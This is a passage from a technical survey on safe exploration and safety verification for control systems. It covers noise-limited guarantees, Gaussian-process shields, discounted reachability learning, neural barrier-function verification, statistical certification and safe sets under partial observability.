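Brogat-Motte and colleagues simulated a vehicle that had to stay inside a square 20 units wide and finish within 2.5 units of the centre. The square had strong noise around one point. After 1,000 rounds of exploration, they compared predicted and actual safety for 1,000 plans.

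| Required probability of safety and reset | Mean squared error of predicted safety |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.70 |
| 70% | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.37 |
| No requirement | 0.002 |

The strictest agent's error of 0.70 is very large for a probability, and it arises because the agent explored only a small share of the plans. Away from the data, this kind of regression predicts values closer to zero, which here means certain failure. Most of the errors are therefore probably on the side of caution, but the agent has learned little about the plans it wasn't allowed to try.

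### Why unbounded noise rules out safety forever

The guarantee of Brogat-Motte and colleagues covers a fixed period. If the noise is unbounded, no useful guarantee can cover an indefinitely long one. Gaussian noise, for example, has no largest value, so at every step there is some chance of a disturbance large enough to push the system out of a bounded constraint set, whatever the controller does. If that chance is at least p at every step, the probability of staying in the set for T steps is at most (1 − p)ᵀ, which shrinks to zero as T grows. With p at one in a million and ten steps per second, this upper bound is about 42% after a day and 0.2% after a week.

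Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, consider disturbances that can take any value within known bounds. They prove that the system has a positive probability of staying in the constraint set forever, from at least one starting state, if and only if the constraint set contains a robust invariant set. Once the system is in a robust invariant set, no disturbance within the bounds can push it out. Accepting some risk therefore allows the system to start outside a robust set, but the constraint set must still contain one. Wu and colleagues first compute a robust set from the bounds, then use samples of the disturbance to certify states from which the system will probably reach that set safely.

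Uncertainty about fixed dynamics doesn't accumulate in this way. If the brakes are weaker than the model predicts, they are weaker on every run, whereas noise brings a new risk at every step. This is why the 2017 theorem can hold for all time. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) has the same aim and constructs a set in which the system stays forever with probability 1 − δ.

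For systems with unbounded noise, researchers use a weaker form of the viability kernel. It contains the states from which some control strategy avoids failure for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (2010) defines such a kernel for any confidence level. At 100% confidence, it equals the robust kernel if the set of possible disturbance sequences is countable and each sequence has positive probability.

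### Learning with a finite-horizon kernel

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) applies the finite-horizon kernel to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Its method, Dyna-SAuR, needs a definition of failure and some initial data, but no initial safe controller. It trains an ensemble of networks to predict the dynamics, then uses this model to train a safety filter. The filter learns to avoid both failures and state-action pairs for which the model's predictions are too uncertain. The agent then explores the real environment with the filter applied to its actions. The data it collects make the model more certain about more state-action pairs, so the next filter can allow more of them.

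Eisele and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a cart that balances a pole, with four state variables, and on a two-legged walker with 17. Over ten runs of each task, it had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the three methods they compared it with, and at most one failure on the cart task. Its rewards were at least as high as those of the other two safe methods, but lower on both tasks than those of a method that did not account for safety.

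The region where the model's uncertainty was low grew less on the walker than on the cart, and performance on the walker stagnated. Eisele and colleagues list expansion in high-dimensional spaces as a limitation. They do not prove that the filter is safe in the real environment, and an ensemble can be wrong even where its uncertainty is low. The failure count also excludes any failures that happened while the initial data were being collected.

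### Shielding with a backup controller

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a proof but relies on more assumptions. The agent starts with a simple backup controller and a control invariant set. Once the system is in that set, the controller keeps it there under every disturbance. A shield, the usual name for a safety filter in reinforcement learning, uses a Gaussian process to predict what would happen if the system took the proposed action and then followed the backup controller for N steps. For each step, it predicts an ellipsoid that should contain the real state with high probability. The shield allows the action if every ellipsoid avoids the failure set and the last one lies inside the invariant set. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

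The agent can therefore leave the invariant set as long as it can probably get back. Each step carries a small risk that it can't, and the total risk is at most the sum of these risks. With a tolerance of one in 10,000 per step, the risk over 1,000 steps is at most 10%. If the tolerances shrink quickly enough, the sum stays finite even over an unlimited period. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' theorem, because the backup controller already has a robust set to return to.

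Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, with five runs of each. By the end of training, its measured safety probability was 100% on all ten, and on seven it earned the highest reward of the methods that were always safe. On some tasks, though, it earned much less reward than other methods. On a task where a cart had to reach a target speed while balancing a pole, the shielded agent scored 31, compared with 65 for a shield that knew the exact dynamics and 152 for a method that was safe 98% of the time.

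The perfect scores also exclude early training, when the Gaussian process was still inaccurate and the agent sometimes violated the constraints. The theorem assumes accurate confidence bounds, so it doesn't apply to that period, when an exploring agent most needs protection.

It also assumes that the predicted states follow a Gaussian distribution. On one obstacle-avoidance task, a statistical test rejected this at each of the last nine steps of a 20-step prediction. The departures were small, but the test's 5,000 samples are too few to show whether the ellipsoids are accurate to the one-in-100,000 tolerance used in most of the experiments.

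### Guessed smoothness

All the proofs about unknown dynamics depend on a smoothness constant that the data cannot confirm. In the car example, the constant was 0.2 m/s² of braking for each 1 m/s of speed. Suppose that above 10 m/s the braking falls by 0.7 m/s² for each further 1 m/s, so that it is only 2 m/s² at 15 m/s. The first emergency stop does not reveal this. In the second, from 15 m/s, the car hits the wall at about 5.5 m/s. If the engineer had cautiously assumed a constant of 1, the first stop would have raised the limit to only 12.4 m/s.

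For Gaussian processes, the constant is usually the norm bound B, which is harder to interpret than a change in braking. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) examined using the exploration loop to tune controllers, where every setting tried must be safe. As far as they know, all earlier implementations replaced the proven β with a convenient constant, usually 2, and so lost the guarantee. Their experiments showed that this can cause significant violations of the confidence bounds even in fairly benign settings. A valid formula for β restores the guarantee only if B is correct, and they know of no way to derive B from ordinary engineering knowledge.

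Choosing a very large B isn't a solution either. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) warns that the safe set can then become so small that exploration stops. In that paper, Fiedler and colleagues propose basing safety only on a Lipschitz constant and a bound on the noise, which engineers can sometimes get from physics or detailed simulations. The Gaussian process then guides the search but isn't used in the safety check. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the norm from data, proves the method safe, and argues that Lipschitz constants are about as hard to estimate as the norm. However, a Lipschitz constant has physical units, so an engineer can compare it with what is known about brakes.

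### The initial safe set

The loop can enlarge a safe set, but it needs an initial one to start from. If that initial set contains a state from which the agent cannot avoid failure, the agent may fail before it has learned anything. The size of the initial set also affects every later step of the loop.

Goodall and Belardinelli saw this on their hardest task, a one-legged hopping robot with 11 state variables. Their backup controller could only hold the robot near a balanced position, and the invariant set around that position was small. The robot never fell and collected the full reward for staying upright, but the shield overrode the learned controller at every step. They conclude that complex systems need better backup controllers, and that verifying large enough invariant sets for them remains an open problem.

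### Safe states out of reach

Even with correct constants and a good initial set, the agent may never find some of the safe states. Brogat-Motte and colleagues observe that exploration can stop at the edge of the connected region of safe plans where it began. If a band of unsafe plans separates two safe regions, an agent that starts in one will not cross to the other. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) adds a state to its safe set only if the agent can reach it safely and return safely to the states it already knows, so it excludes safe states that have no safe way back.

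A lack of knowledge can also be the obstacle. Suppose a new aircraft can stop before the end of the runway from any speed up to 50 m/s, and takes off at 60 m/s. With known dynamics, 55 m/s is a safe speed, because the pilot can continue and take off. An agent that doesn't know how much lift the wings produce can prove only that it can stop, so it won't go faster than 50 m/s. It will stay on the ground unless the smoothness assumption lets it predict the lift at 60 m/s from tests at lower speeds.

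## When can a trained neural network certify a safe set?

A trained network can certify a safe set once a check separate from its training has bounded its errors. A low training loss is not enough, because it is an average over sampled states and can be low even when the value function has a large error. Checks that cover every state have so far handled small networks and a few state variables. Checks on random samples have handled up to 40 variables, but they allow a small share of the certified states to be unsafe.

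### Why networks replace grids

Three cars on a plane, each with two position coordinates and a heading, have nine state variables. A grid for V with 100 points per variable needs 10¹⁸ points, or about four million terabytes at four bytes per point. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) reports that earlier attempts with seven variables, on very coarse grids, quickly accumulated errors.

Their own network for a nine-variable problem has three layers of 512 units, or fewer than a million weights. It takes a state as input and outputs V, so the memory it needs depends on how complicated V is, not on grid spacing. La Rocca and colleagues reduce the work further by training only on states computed to lie exactly on the edge of the viability kernel. On systems with up to six variables, their method was more than twice as accurate as earlier methods for the same computing time.

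A grid program enforces the Bellman equation at every grid point. Training a neural network only reduces violations of the equation at the sampled states, without limiting how large they can be elsewhere.

### Reinforcement learning with a discount

The safety Bellman equation, V(x) = min{l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u))}, is awkward to learn from. Applying its right-hand side to two different guesses can leave them as far apart as before, so repeated updates need not settle on the right answer. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

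V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

Each update now multiplies the largest difference between two guesses by at most γ. Only one function satisfies the equation, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting guess. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that an episode continues for another step and notes that the solution approaches the undiscounted V as γ approaches 1.

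In practice a network Q(x, u) estimates the value of taking control u in state x. For each recorded transition from x to x′, the training loss is

( Q(x, u) − (1 − γ) l(x) − γ min{ l(x), max over u′ of Q(x′, u′) } )².

The loss can be computed from observed next states, without a formula for f. Fisac and colleagues checked their results against exact solutions, and they also learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. Later work, such as *CrossSafe* (2026), uses similar value functions in filters that act on latent states.

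### A discount can hide a failure

Take a system with a margin of +1 that will unavoidably fail in ten steps, after which its margin stays at −1. The true V is −1. The discounted V is also −1 once the system has failed, and one step earlier it is (1 − γ) − γ = 1 − 2γ. Each further step back multiplies the gap between V and 1 by γ, so ten steps before the failure

V = 1 − 2γ¹⁰.

This is −0.81 at γ = 0.99 but +0.30 at γ = 0.9, so even a perfectly trained network with γ = 0.9 would classify the doomed state as safe. In this example, V is negative only when γⁿ exceeds one half, where n is the number of steps to failure, so it gives at most 6 steps of warning at γ = 0.9 and 68 at γ = 0.99.

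Any error from discounting overestimates safety. Mixing in some of the current margin can raise the right-hand side of the equation but never lower it, so the discounted V is never below the true one. The region where the discounted V is non-negative is therefore an outer approximation of the viability kernel, and it can include states from which the agent cannot stay safe.

Chenevert, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems Using Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients*, use a discount that keeps the boundary in the right place. Leaving out disturbances, their equation for staying inside a constraint set is

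W(x) = min{ l(x), γ max over u of W(f(x, u)) },

and they train a network on the squared difference between the two sides. In the example W is −γ¹⁰, which is negative for every γ. But W is zero throughout the viability kernel and never positive, so a network has to distinguish zero from slightly less than zero. At γ = 0.9, a failure 100 steps away gives W = −0.00003, which even a small training error would swamp.

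*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticizes some discounted equations for changing what the value means in order to converge, and proposes one that leaves the boundary unchanged. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts the value of arriving safely at a known base set. For a fixed controller, this discount doesn't change which states have positive value.

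### A small residual can hide a large error

The Bellman residual is the difference between the two sides of the equation when a trained network stands in for V. If it is at most r in every state, the network's largest error E satisfies E ≤ r + γE, because the network is within r of its own update and the update is within γE of the solution. Hence

E ≤ r / (1 − γ).

Raising γ to reveal distant failures also increases the error that a given residual allows. A residual of 0.01 allows an error of up to 0.1 when γ = 0.9, but up to 1 when γ = 0.99, which is as large as the safety margin in the example.

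The error grows because each state's value depends on the next state's value. If the network in the example overshoots by 0.01 at every step back from the failure, its value n steps before the failure is 2 − 3γⁿ. At γ = 0.99, this turns positive 41 steps before the failure instead of 69, so a system 50 steps from an unavoidable crash looks safe. An engineer usually doesn't know r, because training measures the average residual over samples, not the largest one.

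### Training on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation

DeepReach, the method of Bansal and Tomlin, uses a time limit in place of a discount. V(x, t) is the smallest margin that the best control strategy can secure between time t and a final time T. It satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi equation

min{ ∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V), l(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x),

where H is again the Hamiltonian, now computed for the worst disturbance if there are any. The training loss at a sampled state and time is

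λ |min{ ∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V), l(x) − V(x, t) }|,

plus |V(x, T) − l(x)| for samples at the final time. That extra term rules out false solutions such as constants. The weight λ balances the two parts.

The method needs a formula for f but no solved examples. It also needs accurate gradients, so Bansal and Tomlin built the network from sine functions. The more common types of network had errors about ten times larger. Training begins at the final time and gradually works backwards.

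DeepReach misclassified 0.43% of the volume after 16 hours of training on a three-variable pursuit problem with a known answer. A nine-variable version with one pursuer and two evaders took 20 hours. Its solution showed positions from which the pursuer can force the evaders to collide with each other, which analyzing each pair of vehicles separately misses. Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that the network will inevitably make errors and that these errors make theoretical guarantees difficult.

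Many of these experiments also use a horizon of about one second, and a car that can avoid a crash for one second may not be able to avoid one for two. Unless V has stopped changing as the horizon grows, even an exact solution gives an outer approximation of the viability kernel, as the deletion algorithm does when stopped early.

Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) found in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* that DeepReach can fail on easy problems, and that its value function can be far from correct even when the training loss looks low. For a drone moving up and down between a floor and a ceiling, it produced a safe set that was far too large. For a model racing car, the network just reproduced the current margin l, so it classified the car as safe until it left the track.

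They address this by giving the network approximate values of V to train on. From each sampled state, they simulate 100 control sequences, keep the best, vary it and repeat, for ten rounds in all. The smallest margin along the best run becomes the training label for that state. Since the controller could use that sequence, the label can't overstate V, apart from errors due to the time step, but it may understate it. The network then trains on the labels and the equation together. In the last phase, the loss weights the error of classing a doomed state as safe 100 times more heavily.

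### Training a barrier function

A network can also represent a control barrier function h directly. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, train one by sampling states and adding up three main penalties, each with its own weight:

- s(δ − h(x)) for states in the constraint set, where h should be positive;
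- s(h(x) + δ) for states in the failure set, where h should be negative;
- s(−max over u of ḣ(x, u) − αh(x)) for states in the constraint set, where some control should satisfy the barrier condition.

Here, s is a smooth version of max(0, ·), δ is a small margin and α is a positive constant. A fourth penalty adds weight to the failure states with the highest h.

These penalties conflict wherever the constraint set contains states from which failure is unavoidable. For example, a car 20 m from a wall at 20 m/s cannot stop in time if its maximum braking is 8 m/s². A valid h must be negative there, but the first penalty pushes it up. Training therefore ends in a compromise, and the size of the final loss does not show whether h is valid. When Feng and colleagues trained a neural barrier function for the racing car as a comparison, the set it labeled safe overlapped heavily with the failure set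 after 20 hours of training.

### What an error bound gives, and what it leaves open

If someone can prove that the learned value V̂ is within ε of the true V in every state, the rest is easy. Wherever V̂(x) ≥ ε,

V(x) ≥ V̂(x) − ε ≥ 0,

so the region where V̂ is at least ε lies inside the viability kernel. For a discounted network, ε must also cover the error from the discount itself. That error alone was 1.3 in the ten-step example at γ = 0.9.

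The bound proves that some strategy keeps the system safe, but the learned policy may follow a different one. For example, suppose ε is 0.4 and a state where turning left leads to a true value of 0.3 and turning right leads to −0.3. If the current margin is 1, the state's true value is 0.3.

| | True V | Learned V̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| After turning left | 0.3 | 0 |
| After turning right | −0.3 | 0.05 |

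Every error is below 0.4, and the current state is correctly certified because 0.5 exceeds 0.4. But the learned policy turns right, towards the higher learned value, and the system fails. A safety filter that requires V̂ ≥ 0.4 at the next state doesn't help, since it rejects both turns and then falls back on the same policy. Failure is avoidable from every state in the certified region, but the region is not control invariant, because both turns leave it.

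A stronger check therefore also tests the policy. Let J(x) be the smallest margin when the learned policy runs from x. No policy can do better than the best strategy, so J is at most V. If J(x) is positive, then x is safe and the learned policy keeps it safe, at least over the horizon tested.

### Checking every state

Formal verification searches for a state that violates the required conditions until it finds one or proves that none exists. In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) apply this to networks trained on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. They prove that if the error at the final time is at most ε₁ and the residual is at most ε₂ everywhere, then V̂ is within ε₁ + ε₂(T − t) of the true value.

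An SMT solver, a program that decides whether any numbers satisfy a logical formula, is used to prove these two bounds. The formula states that one of the bounds fails. The solver tolerates small numerical deviations, so a counterexample may be spurious, but if the solver reports that none exists, both bounds are proved. After each counterexample, the network is retrained with extra samples near it.

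The test system had two variables, position and velocity, and the network had a single layer of 16 neurons. The solver proved an error bound of 0.30 in 23 minutes. It refuted a bound of 0.27 in 22 seconds, but proved that bound in 46 minutes after the network was retrained. The smallest bound it proved was 0.243, which took another 92 minutes. That bound is still large, because the margin function in the test never falls below −0.5.

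Vertovec and colleagues check barrier functions faster with a form of branch and bound:

1. Divide the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three.
2. On each piece, compute linear functions that lie above and below h, its gradient and the dynamics, and combine them into bounds on the barrier condition.
3. If the bounds prove the condition, certify the piece. If they prove a violation, reject h.
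4. If they prove neither, split the piece along its longest edge and check both halves.

On the easiest benchmark this took 1.7 seconds, compared with 635 seconds for an SMT solver on the same network. The verifier also checked a network of 512 neurons in 145 seconds, while the solver ran out of time. But a cart balancing a pole, with four state variables and only 128 neurons, took 36 minutes and required splitting the state space into three million pieces, while none of the smaller systems needed more than about 25,000. Training the network doesn't require a grid, but the verifier still has to divide up the state space, and the number of pieces can grow quickly with the number of variables.

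### Checking a random sample

Statistical verification avoids this growth by accepting a small share of errors. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, draw N states at random from the candidate safe set, simulate the learned policy from each and count the failures, k. If ε and β satisfy

Σ from i = 0 to k of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

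then with confidence 1 − β at most a fraction ε of the set is unsafe. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer if the unsafe fraction were exactly ε. The result comes from scenario optimisation, which solves a problem using randomly drawn constraints and bounds the probability that a new one is violated.

If there are no failures, the condition reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β. For ε = 0.1% and β = 10⁻¹⁶, about 36,800 simulations are enough, whether the system has 2 variables or 40.

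Allowing some failures can enlarge the set considerably. In a nine-variable problem where three cars must avoid collisions, a set with no failures in about 3.7 million simulations covered 56% of the state space and was at least 99.999% safe. A larger set with 731 failures covered 81% and was at least 99.974% safe.

Conformal prediction leads to the same guarantee. Its general form starts with n calibration cases, each with a score that measures how bad the error was. To keep the probability that a new score exceeds the threshold at or below α, the rule is to take as the threshold

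the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest calibration score,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 99 scores and α = 5%, this is the 95th smallest. With fewer than 19 scores, the formula asks for a score beyond the largest one, so no finite threshold works.

The rule requires exchangeability, which means that swapping the new case with any calibration case leaves their joint probability unchanged. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the probability that it ranks above the 95th is at most 5%. The rule needs no other assumption about the network or the distribution of its errors. Lin and Bansal use −J(x) as the score and prove that conformal prediction reduces to scenario optimisation, with the same formula for N, k, ε and β.

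Feng and colleagues use this test to decide how far to shrink a learned set. They raise the threshold on V̂ until the remaining states are at least 99.9% safe, with β = 10⁻¹⁶. The table shows the share of the state space left in the set.

| System | State variables | DeepReach alone | With simulated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2, plus one parameter | 0% | 24.6% |
| Racing car | 7 | 0% | 76.1% |
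| Quadrotor | 13 | 71.3% | 93.7% |
| Publisher-subscriber benchmark | 40 | 38.2% | 97.1% |

The drone's true safe set covers 26.2% of the state space, so the improved method recovered nearly all of it. The quadrotor's 71.3% is a weaker result than it seems, because the failure set takes up only 3% of its state space. Training took 2.8 hours for the 40-variable benchmark and five hours for the racing car, which suggests that the shape of the value function affects training time more than the number of variables does.

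The guarantee applies only to a state drawn at random, as does Wang and Jungers's guarantee for almost invariant sets. But a safety filter takes over near the edge of the set, where V̂ is small and mistakes are most likely. If 0.1% of a set is unsafe and that unsafe part lies entirely in the outermost 1% of the volume, one in ten states in that layer is unsafe. A filter that takes over only there could fail one time in ten without contradicting the 99.9% guarantee. The states where it takes over are not exchangeable with the calibration states, so the test would have to sample them in the way the task controller reaches them. Adaptive conformal inference instead keeps adjusting the threshold during use, but it controls only the long-run error rate.

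### A proof about the model

All of these checks need a model of the dynamics. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a formula for f, but the SMT solver and the linear bounds do, and the statistical tests run in simulation. When the true f is unknown, an engineer can substitute a learned model. Vertovec and colleagues point out that their bounds also work when a neural network models the dynamics.

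A safety proof based on a learned dynamics model is guaranteed to hold only for that model. Suppose a car brakes at 8 m/s² in the model but at only 5 m/s² in reality. A verifier can correctly prove that h = d − v²/16 is a valid barrier function for the model, where d is the distance to a wall and v is the car's speed. The proof certifies the car as safe when it is 25 m from the wall at 20 m/s, but the real car would hit the wall at about 12 m/s. A better solver or more simulations would give the same wrong answer because they would use the model's braking rate too.

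An engineer can extend the proof to the real car by verifying the condition for every f within proven bounds on the model error, as in the robust computations for known bounds. Alternatively, the engineer can run the statistical test on the real car, so that the result doesn't depend on the model. But establishing 99.9% safety takes about 36,800 runs without a failure, starting from states all over the set, and the car crashes whenever the test finds a wrongly certified state.

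## What is left of a safe set when part of the state is hidden?

A controller that cannot see the full state must choose one action that is safe in every state the system might be in. A state can therefore be in the viability kernel even though no such controller can keep the system from failing when it starts there. Engineers can still define a safe set and prove that it works, but its members are sets of possible states rather than single states, and there can be exponentially many of them. When the state is continuous, most methods instead assume a limit on the error in the state estimate.

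### A fork with a hidden hazard

Suppose a car is 20 m from a fork in the road, moving at 20 m/s, and a fallen tree blocks one of the two branches just past the fork. The car can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 25 m to stop. Whether the tree is on the left or the right, the car can take the other branch, so both states are in the viability kernel.

If the controller doesn't know which branch is blocked, no action is safe in both states. Either turn hits the tree in one of them. Full braking only lowers the impact speed to 8.9 m/s, and choosing the turn by coin toss still leads to a crash half the time.

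The car is safe again if a road sign 10 m before the fork shows which branch is closed, because the car can drive to the sign and then take the open branch. The same sign just past the fork would come too late. A car travelling at up to 17.9 m/s can also stop before the fork, which gives the controller time to look for the closed branch.

The controller also needs a memory, since the fork may look the same whichever sign the car has passed. *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) describes a proof that any agent that performs well on average across suitable tasks must keep such differences in memory. The proof does not cover differences that the tasks never test, so an agent trained only on open roads might not remember the sign. A single camera image also does not show speed, so *V-MORALS*, a method for predicting from images whether a controller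 will succeed, encodes several consecutive frames together.

### Keeping track of the possible states

The information set I contains every state that is consistent with the controller's past observations and actions. After each control u and new observation y, the controller pushes every member of I through the dynamics and keeps the results that match y:

I′ = { x′ : x′ is in F(x, u) for some x in I, and x′ can produce y }.

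Here F(x, u) is again the set of next states that the dynamics allow. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, define the same update for systems with finitely many states.

At the fork, the information set starts as {L, R}, where L means the tree is on the left and R means it is on the right. Driving on changes the car's position but leaves both possibilities open. A sign showing that the left branch is closed then removes R.

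An engineer can also treat an unknown constant in the dynamics as hidden state. If a car's brakes deliver a deceleration between 2 and 8 m/s², the engineer can add the true deceleration to the state, and a light tap on the brakes then rules out most of the range. The robust computation for known bounds cannot use this information, because its adversary may pick a new value at every step.

### A safe set made of sets

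A collection of information sets is safe if it meets two conditions:

- No set in the collection contains a failure state.
- For every set in the collection, there is a single control after which the updated set is also in the collection, whatever the controller observes next.

The deletion algorithm still works if it is applied to sets of states instead of single states. *Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability and Infinite Executions* gives a version that starts with all sets containing only acceptable states, then repeatedly deletes those from which no action is certain to lead to a remaining set. For a car that can no longer stop, this deletes {L, R} at the fork, because turning either way hits the tree in one of the two states. It keeps {L} and {R}. Further back along the road, {L, R} is kept if there is a sign ahead, because driving on then leads to either {L}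 or {R}. Without a sign, driving on leads to the deleted set at the fork, so the next pass deletes the earlier {L, R} as well.

The result accounts for the benefit of actions that gather information, such as slowing down to look. The union of two safe sets is safe when the full state is visible, but not always when part of it is hidden. Here {L} and {R} are each safe, but {L, R} is not. The union is guaranteed to be safe only if the same strategy works for both sets. Any non-empty subset of a safe information set is also safe, because the controller can ignore the extra information and follow the strategy for the larger set.

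### Possible states and probable states

A controller can also keep a belief, which assigns a probability b(x) to each state. Bayes' rule gives the update

b′(x′) ∝ P(y | x′) · Σ over x of P(x′ | x, u) b(x).

If the tree is on the left with 99% probability, turning right is safe with 99% probability. A filter that tolerates a 1% risk allows the turn, but a worst-case filter blocks it because the tree could still be on the right.

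If the risk must be exactly zero, every state with positive probability counts, however unlikely it is. Two beliefs that assign positive probability to the same states are therefore either both safe or both unsafe. This makes the worst-case version insensitive to errors in the sizes of those probabilities, but it can also make observations useless. If sensor noise has no upper limit, every reading is possible in every state, so no observation rules out any state.

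### Which questions an algorithm can answer

A system with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty information sets, which is about a million for n = 20. Observations reduce this number, because every state in an information set must be consistent with the latest observation. If the 20 states fall into four groups of five and the controller always sees which group it is in, only 4 × 31 = 124 sets can occur.

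The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has finitely many states, actions and observations, and a probability for every transition. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) and the work of Chatterjee and colleagues show which questions about POMDPs an algorithm can answer. In the table, "undecidable" means no algorithm gives the right answer for every POMDP. "EXPTIME-complete" means an algorithm exists, but its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the POMDP.

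| Is there a strategy that… | Any strategy | Finite memory only |
|---|---|---|
| never enters the failure set, with probability 1? | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| never enters it, with probability above 0? | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| enters it only finitely often, with probability 1? | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| enters it only finitely often, with at least a given probability between 0 and 1? | undecidable | undecidable |

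An algorithm can decide whether a safe set exists in the worst-case sense, which is the question in the first row, but it is undecidable whether some strategy avoids failure forever with a probability of at least 99%.

Rintanen explains that worst-case questions are easier because a worst-case requirement holds if every run satisfies it, so an algorithm can check each run separately. An expected value depends on the probabilities of all the runs together, and infinitely long runs make it intractable to calculate. If runs are limited to T steps, there are only finitely many possible histories, so an algorithm could in principle compare every deterministic strategy, although the number of strategies grows extremely fast with T.

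Even the decidable questions can be impractical to answer if the system has a compact description. Five yes-or-no variables give 32 states and about 4.3 billion information sets. Rintanen's worst-case problem takes time doubly exponential in the number of variables.

### Winning regions and shields

Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, avoid listing all the sets. They look for a winning region, a collection of information sets from which some strategy reaches a goal with probability 1 and enters the failure set with probability 0. Their algorithm builds the region from the inside:

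1. A SAT solver, a program that finds values that make a logical formula true, looks for a simple strategy that wins from some information set not yet covered.
2. The algorithm adds the sets from which this strategy wins to the region.
3. It lets later strategies switch to this one as a shortcut, and searches again.

One example is a small maze with three passages that look the same. Going south leads to the goal from the middle passage and to traps from the outer two. An agent in an outer passage has to go north first and south later, which a strategy based only on the current view cannot do. The solver first finds a strategy for the corridor to the north. It can then solve the outer passages by having the agent go north and switch to that strategy.

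Every intermediate region is an inner approximation, so an engineer can stop this algorithm early and still have a valid guarantee, which is not true of the deletion algorithm. But it may never find the largest region, though it did on the test problems where the comparison was possible.

Junges and colleagues tested the method on 12 grid-world problems, using one core of a laptop. It finished all of them, taking 753 seconds on the slowest, which had 816 states and about 7.7 × 10²⁵ information sets. A standard model checker, which worked on the full collection of sets, finished only three within 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory.

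The number of states is a poor guide to how hard a problem is. One problem with 4,232 states and 2,202 different observations had about 110 million information sets. Another had only 37 states, but with just four observations it had about 1.1 billion information sets.

A shield built from a winning region allows an action only if every information set that could follow is also in the region. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, combined such shields with deep reinforcement learning. Their agents that received the information set as an extra input but had no shield still made unsafe choices during training, because knowing where the system might be does not reveal which actions lead to failure later. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) uses the same kind of region to restrict a planner.

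The shield needs a list of possible transitions but not their probabilities. To guarantee that the agent avoids failure, the list must contain every transition that the real system can make. Extra entries only make the shield more cautious. To guarantee that the agent also reaches its goal, the list must be exact, since an invented transition could be the only route to the goal. Carr and colleagues also found that agents could stay safe after the shield was gradually switched off, but the proof no longer covers them then.

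### Barrier functions for an estimated state

A drone or a car has infinitely many states, so nobody can list its information sets. Instead, control engineers usually use an observer, a program that combines measurements with a model to produce a state estimate x̂. If the true state x is always within ε of x̂, a ball of radius ε around x̂ contains the information set. The filter must then choose a control that is safe for every state in the ball.

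Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, do this by adding a margin to the barrier condition. When the control enters the dynamics linearly, the rate of change of h has the form p(x) + q(x)u. Their condition is

p(x̂) + q(x̂)u − ε(L_p + L_α + L_q‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂)),

where L_p, L_q and L_α are Lipschitz constants of p, q and α(h(x)). The subtracted term is the most that the condition could worsen between the estimate and the true state. Part of it grows with the size of the command, because the effect of the command is itself uncertain. The filter therefore has to solve a second-order cone program, which is somewhat harder than a quadratic program but still fast enough for real-time use.

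In the example of the car approaching a wall, h is the road that would be left after the car stops, and α(h) = 2h. If only the distance is uncertain, by up to 5 m, then at 20 m/s the filter starts braking when the sensor reads 40 m instead of 35 m. The reading must be at least 30 m at that speed, so that the car has the 25 m it needs to stop even if the reading is 5 m too high.

*Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2022) allows the bound on the estimation error to change over time. If the bound is M(t) and h has Lipschitz constant L, then h(x) is at least h(x̂) − L·M(t), so keeping that quantity non-negative keeps the true state safe. If M(t) shrinks fast enough and the system starts with enough margin, the filter can apply the ordinary barrier condition to the estimate. With α(h) = 2h, M(t) has to shrink at least as fast as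 e^(−2t), so the observer's error must go to zero.

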